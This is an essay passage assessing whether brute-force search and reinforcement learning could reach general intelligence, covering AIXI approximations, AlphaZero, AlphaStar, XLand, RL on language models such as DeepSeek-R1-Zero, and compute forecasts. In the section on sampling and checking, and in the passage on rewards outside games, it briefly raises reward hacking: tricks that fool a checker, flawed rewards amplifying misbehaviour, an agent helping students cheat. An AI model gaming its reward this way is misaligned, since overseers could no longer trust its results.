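Averaging over all the trees that use up to the last D bits, one tree at a time, would take about 2^(2^D) steps. In the hardest test, D was 96, so the number of steps would have more than 10^28 digits. Context tree weighting computes the same average, which gives smaller trees more weight, in about D steps per bit. This works because the trees overlap, so one calculation can be reused for many of them. Arbitrary programs don't share structure in this way, so the method doesn't help AIXItl.

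The agent plans by simulating a sample of possible futures with its model, giving more samples to actions that have done well so far. In the hardest test, it had four actions and 2^16 possible observations, so the next four cycles could unfold in about 5 × 10^21 ways, even ignoring rewards, and the agent typically sampled 500 of them.

Veness and colleagues tested their agent on nine small games. On the eight simplest, which included tic-tac-toe, some mazes and a three-card version of poker, it matched or beat two other learning programs and came close to optimal play. But it learned slowly, needing five million cycles of experience for the poker game, and in two other games it took more than ten seconds to make each decision.

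The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent didn't know the layout of the maze and could see ghosts and food only in a straight line. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with more experience and more sampling.

This is evidence that an agent modelled on AIXI can improve with compute, but only within narrow limits. Veness and colleagues say that the agent will do badly wherever short suffix trees predict badly, and that it could not cope with real images or sound. It also could not plan far enough ahead to see the benefit of exploring, so it lost AIXI's ability to decide when exploring is worthwhile, and they made it take random actions instead. In Pac-Man, nearly all its actions were random at first, and about half still were after 70,000 cycles.

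The agent also lost AIXI's general guarantee. It provably learns to predict environments in which the next percept depends on a fixed number of recent ones, a tiny part of what AIXI covers. Any replacement would have a similar problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation of Solomonoff's predictor can have any of its optimality properties. A small version's success is therefore evidence about that particular algorithm, and the theorem about AIXI does not strengthen that evidence.

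### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can also learn to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so the training data roughly follow the universal prior. In theory, a network with enough capacity would converge to Solomonoff's predictions if it learned perfectly from unlimited data of this kind. The actual networks trained on about 16 billion symbols, none of them written by people.

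Larger networks predicted better. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also did slightly better than chance on 15 tasks they had not been trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on data from random suffix trees. The largest Transformer matched context tree weighting, the best possible predictor for such data.

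The Transformers, trained on sequences of 256 symbols, did badly on sequences of 1,024. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause may be how the models encoded each symbol's position, which would make the flaw fixable.

The choice of data is a bigger problem. A random program could print the works of Shakespeare, but almost never will. Grau-Moya and colleagues made interesting programs 137 times as common by changing how they sampled them, and proved that such changes need not make the predictor less universal. Even so, they point out that the books, code and conversations used to train language models suit human tasks far better than the output of sampled programs. Their networks also only predict, without taking actions or receiving rewards, so they replace only the prediction half of AIXI.

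### An agent that predicts its own reward

Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, which means the agent learns directly which actions lead to reward, without predicting everything else that will happen. Until recently, every agent with a proof of optimality like AIXI's needed a model of its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes the first exception, an agent called AIQI. For each possible action, AIQI predicts the total reward it will receive over the next several steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally a random one.

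Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually performs within any chosen margin of the best possible policy. The proof requires the correct reward predictor to be among the agent's hypotheses, which is hard to arrange because future reward depends on what the agent itself will do. They meet this condition using reflective oracles, idealised devices that no one can build and that Meulemans and colleagues also rely on. The proof gives no upper bound on how long the learning takes.

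A computable version, which uses context tree weighting, earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same running time on three games, because it doesn't have to simulate possible futures. MC-AIXI-CTW can still reach optimal play on them with orders of magnitude more compute. The games were rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, three-card poker and a 4 × 4 grid, all from the tests by Veness and colleagues. More than fifteen years later, direct approximations of AIXI are still being tested on the same toy games. The larger successes came from neural networks that have no theoretical guarantees.

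### AlphaZero

The first AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and overtook that version after 36 hours of training, whereas the original had trained for months. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard human corner openings, then came to prefer better variations.

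Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The result was AlphaZero, which repeats the following steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates how good each move is and who will win.
2. A search uses these estimates to look ahead along promising lines, which gives a better judgement of each move than the network alone.
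3. The program plays both sides of a game with moves chosen by the search.
4. Training adjusts the network to agree more closely with the search's choices and with the final result.

The improved network then makes the next search better, and so on.

| Game | Training time to overtake a strong program | Result of a later 100-game match |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
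| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after three days of training |

Training took only hours because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the chess training at about 44 million games in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 games a second. Each of the older chips could perform at most 9.2 × 10^13 simple operations per second, so the whole run used no more than about 1.5 × 10^22 operations.

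All this training made AlphaZero's play much less brute-force than Stockfish's. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won because its network had learned which positions were worth examining.

AlphaZero was given the rules of chess but no knowledge of strategy. It needed the rules for its search as well as for playing legal moves. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so each network's skill was limited to one game.

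### AlphaStar and the help of human replays

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build bases and armies in real time and can't see most of what their opponent is doing. In 2019, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their system AlphaStar had reached the game's top rank, Grandmaster, and played better than 99.8% of ranked human players. Training took roughly 10^23 FLOP.

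Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaStar began by imitating replays of human games. A player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game can last thousands of steps, so an agent that starts with random actions will hardly ever find a sensible strategy. The developers also rewarded AlphaStar for following human strategies during later training so that it wouldn't forget them. Agents trained without any human data were much weaker.

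So StarCraft II was hard to learn from scratch with 10^23 FLOP, even though it has a perfect simulator and a clear winner. Much more compute or a better way to explore might have made the human replays unnecessary, but AlphaStar is not evidence that either would have.

### Agents for games they have never seen

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tried to train an agent for a family of tasks. They built XLand, software that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to keep out of an opponent's sight. The agent sees the world from its own position, receives a description of its goal, and earns a reward for every moment the goal is met.

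Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of these tasks did not work. Stooke and colleagues had to keep changing the tasks to match the agents' current abilities, and each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the one before. The final agents had trained on 700,000 different games. DeepMind estimated that each agent had experienced 200 billion steps, which would take about 850 years at human playing speed.

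The agents scored at least some reward on every test task that people could solve, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had never trained on. When an agent didn't know what to do, it often tried things out until it reached a rewarding situation. This behavior was useful in many games but rarely the best strategy.

Earlier training also made new tasks easier to learn. Another 100 million steps of training on a single new task took about 30 minutes and often improved the agent's score dramatically, while an agent that started from scratch often failed completely. This is good evidence of transfer, although 100 million steps equal about five months of play at human speed.

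A later agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), adapted faster. It attempted each task several times and remembered its earlier attempts, so it could change its behaviour without further training. Some tasks required it to experiment first, for example to find out what happened when two objects touched. It adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did.

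All of these tests took place in XLand, where the controls and physics stay the same from one task to the next. In the 2021 version, the movable objects came in three colours and four shapes. The results show that reinforcement learning can produce skills that carry over to new tasks if people supply a large enough family of related tasks, but not that those skills would transfer from XLand to mathematics, conversation or even a real room.

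### A learning rule that a machine discovered

People usually design the rule by which a reinforcement learning agent learns from experience. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind found one automatically. Many agents played a range of games, while a separate neural network determined how each agent updated its behaviour and predictions. Training adjusted this network so that the agents earned more reward.

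Oh and colleagues first used 57 Atari video games to discover a learning rule. It outperformed every existing hand-designed rule on those games, and several leading rules on games not used to discover it. A rule discovered with 103 environments did even better on unfamiliar tests.

This supports premise 1 more directly than another board game win would, because the search produced a learning algorithm, and more varied experience produced a better one. The rule also transferred more widely than AlphaZero's skills did, since an agent could use it to learn a new game from scratch. But people chose what kind of rule to look for, gradients guided the search, and all the environments were games or simulations. The experiment shows that machines can improve on human designs for reinforcement learning, but not that any such rule could learn everything people can do.

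### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that the abilities people associate with intelligence all help an agent to get reward. A squirrel trying to get as much food as possible needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. On this view, perception, memory and social skill do not need separate goals, because an agent needs all of them to maximise a single reward in a rich environment. They also conjectured that a powerful enough reinforcement learner in such an environment would develop general intelligence in practice.

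Intelligence would plausibly help an agent earn reward in a complicated world, but the brute-force argument also requires that trial and error will find that intelligence with a feasible amount of experience. "Reward Is Enough," by Silver and colleagues, doesn't guarantee how much experience this would take. Natural evolution supports the paper's view that reward can produce intelligence, since reproductive success is a simple kind of reward, but Cotra estimates that evolution took 10^41 FLOP.

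In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that AI is ready to move toward learning from experience because human data in fields like mathematics and science is running out. They expect future agents to learn over years from a continuous stream of their own actions and observations. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Genewein and colleagues also think that data agents generate themselves, in simulation and in the real world, may make up for a shortage of human data.

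One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in formal language and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning. That is impressive evidence for learning from experience, but AlphaProof still started with human data, as do language models that get reinforcement learning after pretraining.

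Critics have three main objections to extending the record in games to the rest of the world. They concern simulators, rewards and exploration.

AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and very fast. Trials in the real world are much slower, but money can partly make up for this by buying more robots. Ten thousand robots working in parallel could finish 44 million one-hour trials in about six months. Parallel trials don't help, though, when each one depends on the result of the last, or when a single trial takes years.

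An imperfect simulator is faster but leaves things out, and Silver and Sutton, who wrote *Era of Experience* together, seem to be taking different approaches. Silver's new company plans to use simulation. Sutton has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. On a Sequoia Capital podcast, he and Javed called synthetic data "a big mistake".

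The "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is too complex for any agent to learn it once and then stop. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea by treating the agent as a small part of the computation that makes up its world. Such an agent always has less capacity than its environment, however large it grows. In their experiments, standard deep networks struggled to keep learning new predictions, while a simpler linear kind did better as it grew. If that result holds more widely, extra compute will not be enough for lifelong learning without better networks.

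Rewards are also harder to define outside games and simulations. The rules of chess define who has won, and XLand's software can check whether an agent is holding a purple sphere. Exam results only roughly measure learning, and an agent rewarded for them could help students cheat. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward based on user feedback. This might work well, but it makes the agent depend on human judgement again, and people can't give feedback millions of times a day.

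An agent can learn from a reward only if it sometimes gets one. If an agent has ten choices at each step and gets a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, random exploration will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts. Self-play avoids this problem in Go because every game has a winner, even when both sides play at random, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. An agent trying to design a drug has no such opponent to guarantee that some attempts are rewarded or to keep the difficulty matched to its skill.

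An agent can also learn the wrong strategy when success is rare. Kim and Lee describe a game in which the agent gets a full reward for pressing the right button several times in a row, nothing if it starts correctly and then makes a mistake, and a small reward for starting with any other button. If AIQI learns from the record of a player who nearly always makes a mistake, it wrongly rates the small, safe reward as better, and more of the same data strengthens that estimate.

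These objections don't rule out the approach. XLand dealt with distant rewards by giving agents easier tasks first, and better exploration methods could solve this problem in other environments. But so far, people have solved it by designing suitable tasks or supplying examples. An agent that learned entirely from reward would have to progress from simple tasks to hard ones on its own, in an environment that nobody had designed for it.

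### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of the London company Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026. The company plans to build a "superlearner" without pretraining on human data, which would be the most direct test of this route so far.

In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. Sovereign AI, a British government investment programme, also invested and offered access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026).

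Ineffable's hardware needs differ from those of a language-model company. NVIDIA, which is helping Ineffable design its training system, explains that pretraining sends a fixed set of data through the hardware, while a reinforcement learner produces its data as it goes. The system has to act, observe, score the result and update itself in a tight loop, which puts more strain on memory and on the connections between chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable chose Google Cloud in June to supply NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips.

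In September Ineffable named six more "cofounders". Junhyuk Oh, who led the *Nature* study on discovering learning rules, runs reinforcement learning. Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on AlphaStar and XLand, runs the science team. Chris Apps and Lasse Espeholt also came from DeepMind. Alexandre Laterre came from the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham came from one of Ineffable's first investors.

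These announcements concern money, people and hardware, and include no experimental results. The company's plans are evidence that experts and investors take the route seriously, but not yet that it works.

If a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about a billion dollars, Ineffable's first funding round would pay for roughly one. That is about ten thousand times the compute used for AlphaStar, but far below Cotra's estimate for evolution. Ineffable cannot match evolution's search, so it is betting on finding a vastly more efficient learning method. Kahn takes Oh's arrival as a sign that the company will use AI to look for one.

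## Large reinforcement learning runs on language models

Ineffable Intelligence plans to use no human data, but the leading AI companies start with as much as they can get. They pretrain a language model on trillions of words of mostly human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning (RL). The RL stage looks like brute force, since the model learns by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Available compute is enough for this because pretraining has already made good answers fairly likely.

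### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Companies use several versions of the method. One round of a common version works like this:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths question with a known result or a programming task with tests.
2. Have the model write a group of answers, for example 16. The model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the answers differ.
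3. Run a checker on every answer. It may compare the final result with the known one, run the tests, or verify a formal proof. An answer that passes gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0.
4. Use gradients to make the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely, and the tokens in worse-than-average answers less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how far an answer's reward r_i lies from the group's average:

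```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)
```

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each of them gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The model can learn without worked solutions, but someone has to write a reliable checker. Bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still earns the reward, as does any trick that fools the checker. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. Kaplan warned that a flawed reward in even one of them can lead intensive training to amplify misbehaviour.

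### Why pretraining makes the search feasible

A model needs about a billion samples for each success if a correct answer has a probability of 10^−9, and a hundred if the probability is 10^−2. A model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token needs about 7 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take a little over a minute to generate a hundred such answers and 23 years to generate a billion.

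Small improvements in prediction can greatly increase how often a model produces a correct solution. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, and only one token is correct at each position. Random choices from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would succeed once in 10^2500 attempts. A model that picks the right token 96% of the time would succeed about once in a billion attempts, and at 99% about once in 150. Real problems have many correct solutions and allow some mistakes, so the actual chances are better, but they still depend on how well the model predicts each token.

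Going from 10^−9 to 10^−2 makes the search ten million times faster. In Achille and Soatto's theory, the logarithm of the speed-up equals the number of useful bits the data supply, so the data would have to supply about 23 useful bits.

RL on easier problems can then further raise the model's odds of solving a harder one, perhaps enough that it occasionally succeeds and can learn from that problem too. Developers therefore need problems at many levels of difficulty, which serve the same purpose as Valiant's series of targets.

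### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Daya Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-documented example in 2025. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They then applied RL without first training the model on human-written examples of reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format.

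At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer. The model began to check its own work and try other approaches, although training did not specifically reward either habit.

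The RL stage took about 100,000 hours of chip time, or 3.75% of what pretraining had used, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The gain was large for so little compute, but the search had a very favourable start because the base model already solved about one AIME problem in six. If its chance of success had been 10^−9 on every training problem, 5.3 million answers would almost certainly have included no successes.

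DeepSeek had tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and found no meaningful improvement on AIME. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged that the pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some of its reasoning from those answers. R1-Zero is good evidence that trial and error can improve reasoning without human demonstrations at the RL stage, but very little evidence about whether trial and error could have produced the base model.

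### How much compute the RL stage uses

In early 2025, RL was a small part of training. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put typical RL stages for reasoning at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, compared with more than 10^26 for the entire training of xAI's Grok 3 model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought at the time that spending $1 million on this stage was enough for major progress.

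RL compute started so low that it had room to grow very fast. OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out in 2025 that tenfold growth every few months would soon bring RL up to the size of the largest training runs. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP takes only two tenfold increases. Once RL reached the size of the largest runs, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

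xAI reported taking this step in July 2025. By its account, the company used a cluster of 200,000 chips to train Grok 4 with RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times as much compute as before. xAI also credited new infrastructure and algorithms with making the training six times as efficient. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many fields, Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools, compared with about 21% for o3. That was the best result at the time, but a modest lead for a run of that size. The comparison is rough because the two models also differed in much else.

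The few available figures for 2026 fit Epoch AI's expectation of a slowdown. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months from 10^24 FLOP, it would have reached about 10^29 FLOP by late 2026. But Kaplan put most of that year's Claude models at under 10^26 FLOP, and backslashN notes that this figure includes RL.

### What RL bought

A direct way to isolate the effect of RL is to compare models of similar quality after pretraining. Developers measure that quality by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss does not reflect any later RL. The scores below are from AECI, Anthropic's internal index of results on many benchmarks, as 机器之心 reports them.

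| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 12 points below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL.

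Some of the gain comes from reasoning models writing long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more compute per answer. RL taught them to use that extra length well, so the table shows the combined effect of RL and longer reasoning. The tests were also not uniform, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions.

Progress also sped up around when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own benchmark index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. RL may not explain all of this acceleration, since it began some months before OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

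If RL did cause the acceleration, the effect may have been a one-time increase in speed. In a late 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's pace was close to steady before and after the jump. Many people credit Anthropic's jump to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did.

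### Curves that level off

The companies change many things between models, so their own results can't show how RL improves with compute. Khatri and colleagues ran a controlled study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of the experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection.

They found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

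```
R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)
```

Here R(C) is the share of answers that pass after the model has used RL compute C, and R_0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

If B is 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, a run using twice C_mid in compute achieves 80% of the possible gain, and a run using ten times C_mid achieves 99%. Another tenfold increase in compute would add less than one percentage point.

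Khatri and colleagues fitted one of these curves to the first 50,000 hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. Their best method, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of about 61%. Some methods that did better in small runs had lower ceilings, so short experiments are misleading unless researchers project the whole curve.

The ceiling depends on choices people make. In one early version, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. On the fitted curve, no amount of extra compute would have made up for that difference. The same change mattered much less once the researchers added their other improvements, so there is more than one way to reach a similar ceiling. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling.

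A better starting model helped even more. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one while using a sixth as much RL compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls model size the most important of the four ways of scaling that the study tested.

These ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A company that keeps adding harder problems and better base models may never reach a ceiling. But the study counts against the simplest brute-force view, that developers can reach superintelligence just by giving a working RL method more compute.

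### One bit per episode

In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then receives the correct one, so it can learn from every token. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may generate thousands of tokens and receive only one result, which is whether the whole attempt passed. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord based an objection on this difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

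If an attempt passes with probability p, its result supplies on average

```
H(p) = −p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p)
```

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is one half, 0.08 bits at 10^−2 and about 3 × 10^−8 bits at 10^−9. Ord estimates that tasks at the limit of what models could do already took more than a million tokens per attempt. A model would then learn less than one bit per million tokens, even at the ideal success rate of 50%. Across the range of task lengths he considers, RL supplies between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

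The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Ord cites the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who points out that a model practising on month-long projects would get only one bit of information from each.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a small amount of information can still be very valuable. Grading its 5.3 million answers as correct or incorrect supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. If each of the 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining supplied only one bit, pretraining provided nearly three million times as much information. Yet the RL stage raised the model's AIME accuracy fivefold. Most of what a model learns from text, such as names, wording and facts, isn't needed for a given task, whereas every bit of reward is about whether its reasoning worked.

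So the calculation is a poor guide to how much ability RL adds per unit of compute, and Ord himself urges care in drawing conclusions from it. It gives a stronger reason to doubt that RL could replace pretraining. A learner that had to acquire language and general knowledge from pass-or-fail results would need far more bits than R1-Zero did. Rewards for intermediate steps would supply more information per attempt, but someone would have to find a reliable way to score those steps.

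In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also tried to measure the returns directly. He used OpenAI's published results for reasoning models to compare spending compute on more RL training with spending it on letting the finished model reason for longer on each question. Matching the improvement from 100 times more reasoning typically took 10,000 times more RL training. On that pattern, a tenfold increase in RL training improves results only about as much as a threefold increase in reasoning.

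Poor returns mattered little while RL used little compute. Increasing RL compute tenfold adds only 9% to total training compute if RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if the two start out equal. Ord concluded that most future gains from this approach would have to come from longer reasoning, which makes a model more expensive to use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Both points are fair. Ord's figure of 10,000 comes from one company's charts and describes the RL methods of that time. Khatri and colleagues have since shown that a better method can change both the speed of improvement and the ceiling on performance.

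### New abilities or old ones

RL may also add no abilities and only make a model use its existing ones more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They used a measure called pass@k, which gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Models trained with RL did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds.

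A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | over 99% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model much better at the problem it could often solve and eliminated its small chance of solving the other. Yue and colleagues found that most of the trained models' successful reasoning was already likely in the base models. On this interpretation, RL searches only among solutions the base model could already produce.

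With many attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck, which weakens this result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model can therefore get credit for a problem it can't reason through. This matters less for programming tasks, where a wrong program rarely passes all the tests.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported the opposite finding in 2025. In their ProRL project, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a wide mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU hours. The trained model solved some kinds of problems that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. The biggest gains came where the starting model had been weakest. Short training on familiar mathematics may therefore mostly sharpen a model's existing abilities, while longer training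 on varied tasks can extend them. However, the starting model had already learned from the output of DeepSeek's larger reasoning model, so it had more than ordinary pretraining.

The strict version of the question also has an uninteresting answer, because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, however small. In a sense, the base model already "contains" every proof. But if a proof takes 10,000 tokens and the model has a 90% chance of choosing each one well, its chance of completing the proof is around 10^−458. Training that raises this chance to one in a hundred has, for practical purposes, produced an ability.

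By 2026, models were getting results that no one could plausibly have obtained by sampling a 2025 base model a few hundred times. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Their software examples include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, many with draft fixes.

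One would expect RL to help most in mathematics and software, where checkers are most reliable. But better pretraining, longer reasoning and software that coordinates many attempts also contributed to the results, and no published experiment removes RL from a 2026 system to measure what is lost. The view that RL can only bring out what earlier base models already did now looks too narrow, though how much of the new ability comes from RL remains an open question.

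### Algorithms and the 10^26 threshold

Kaplan's December 2026 article, which bears on the larger claim that raw compute is enough, credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Some of the Claude models that stayed under 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that the article also predicts that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

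There is reason to take the disclosure seriously. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it hurts the company competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models to regulate, and McCandlish wants to lower it to 10^25, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But the statement covers only "most" of the 2026 models, and Nesov guesses in the backslashN thread that one of the largest used more than 10^26 operations.

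The outside figures fit Kaplan's account. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 2026 frontier model trained with 10^26 FLOP used only five times as much. Over those three years, algorithmic gains of threefold to sixfold a year would multiply to between 27-fold and 216-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms then account for about 67% to 77% of the growth in effective compute. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that algorithms contribute perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress.

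RL for reasoning is an algorithmic advance. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's improvement over GPT-4o to an algorithmic innovation that didn't require much more training compute. Large runs later made the method stronger, but a large run of the older training method would not have produced it.

Language models improved mostly because people changed the procedure, but premise 1 requires a procedure that keeps working when people only add compute. This seriously weakens the argument that language models prove raw compute suffices.

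The contributions of algorithms and compute are harder to separate than these percentages make it seem. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help only in large runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A researcher with little compute would barely notice the benefit, so growth in compute is partly responsible for the progress credited to algorithms.

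Finding better algorithms also takes a lot of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about a billion dollars, a run of 10^26 costs about $100 million, or 1% of that quarter's spending. Some of the rest goes to serving customers, but the final training run is still a small share of the cost of producing a frontier model.

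A defender of brute force can therefore say that compute still drives progress, through a search for better training methods. Human researchers and, increasingly, AI models are a powerful source of new methods to try. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. This may be a fast route to superintelligence. But it depends on researchers and models that already understand a lot about learning, so its success would not show that a simple procedure could reach superintelligence on compute alone.

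## Forecasts built on the argument and how they have fared

Forecasters can predict when a brute-force route will become feasible by estimating how much compute it needs and when someone could afford that much. Cotra's 2020 forecast, the best known of this kind, put transformative AI at around 2050. Most forecasters now think that date was too late. The unexpected progress since then doesn't settle whether brute force works, because much of it came from better algorithms, and nobody has yet used anything like the amounts of compute in the forecast.

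### Cotra's six anchors

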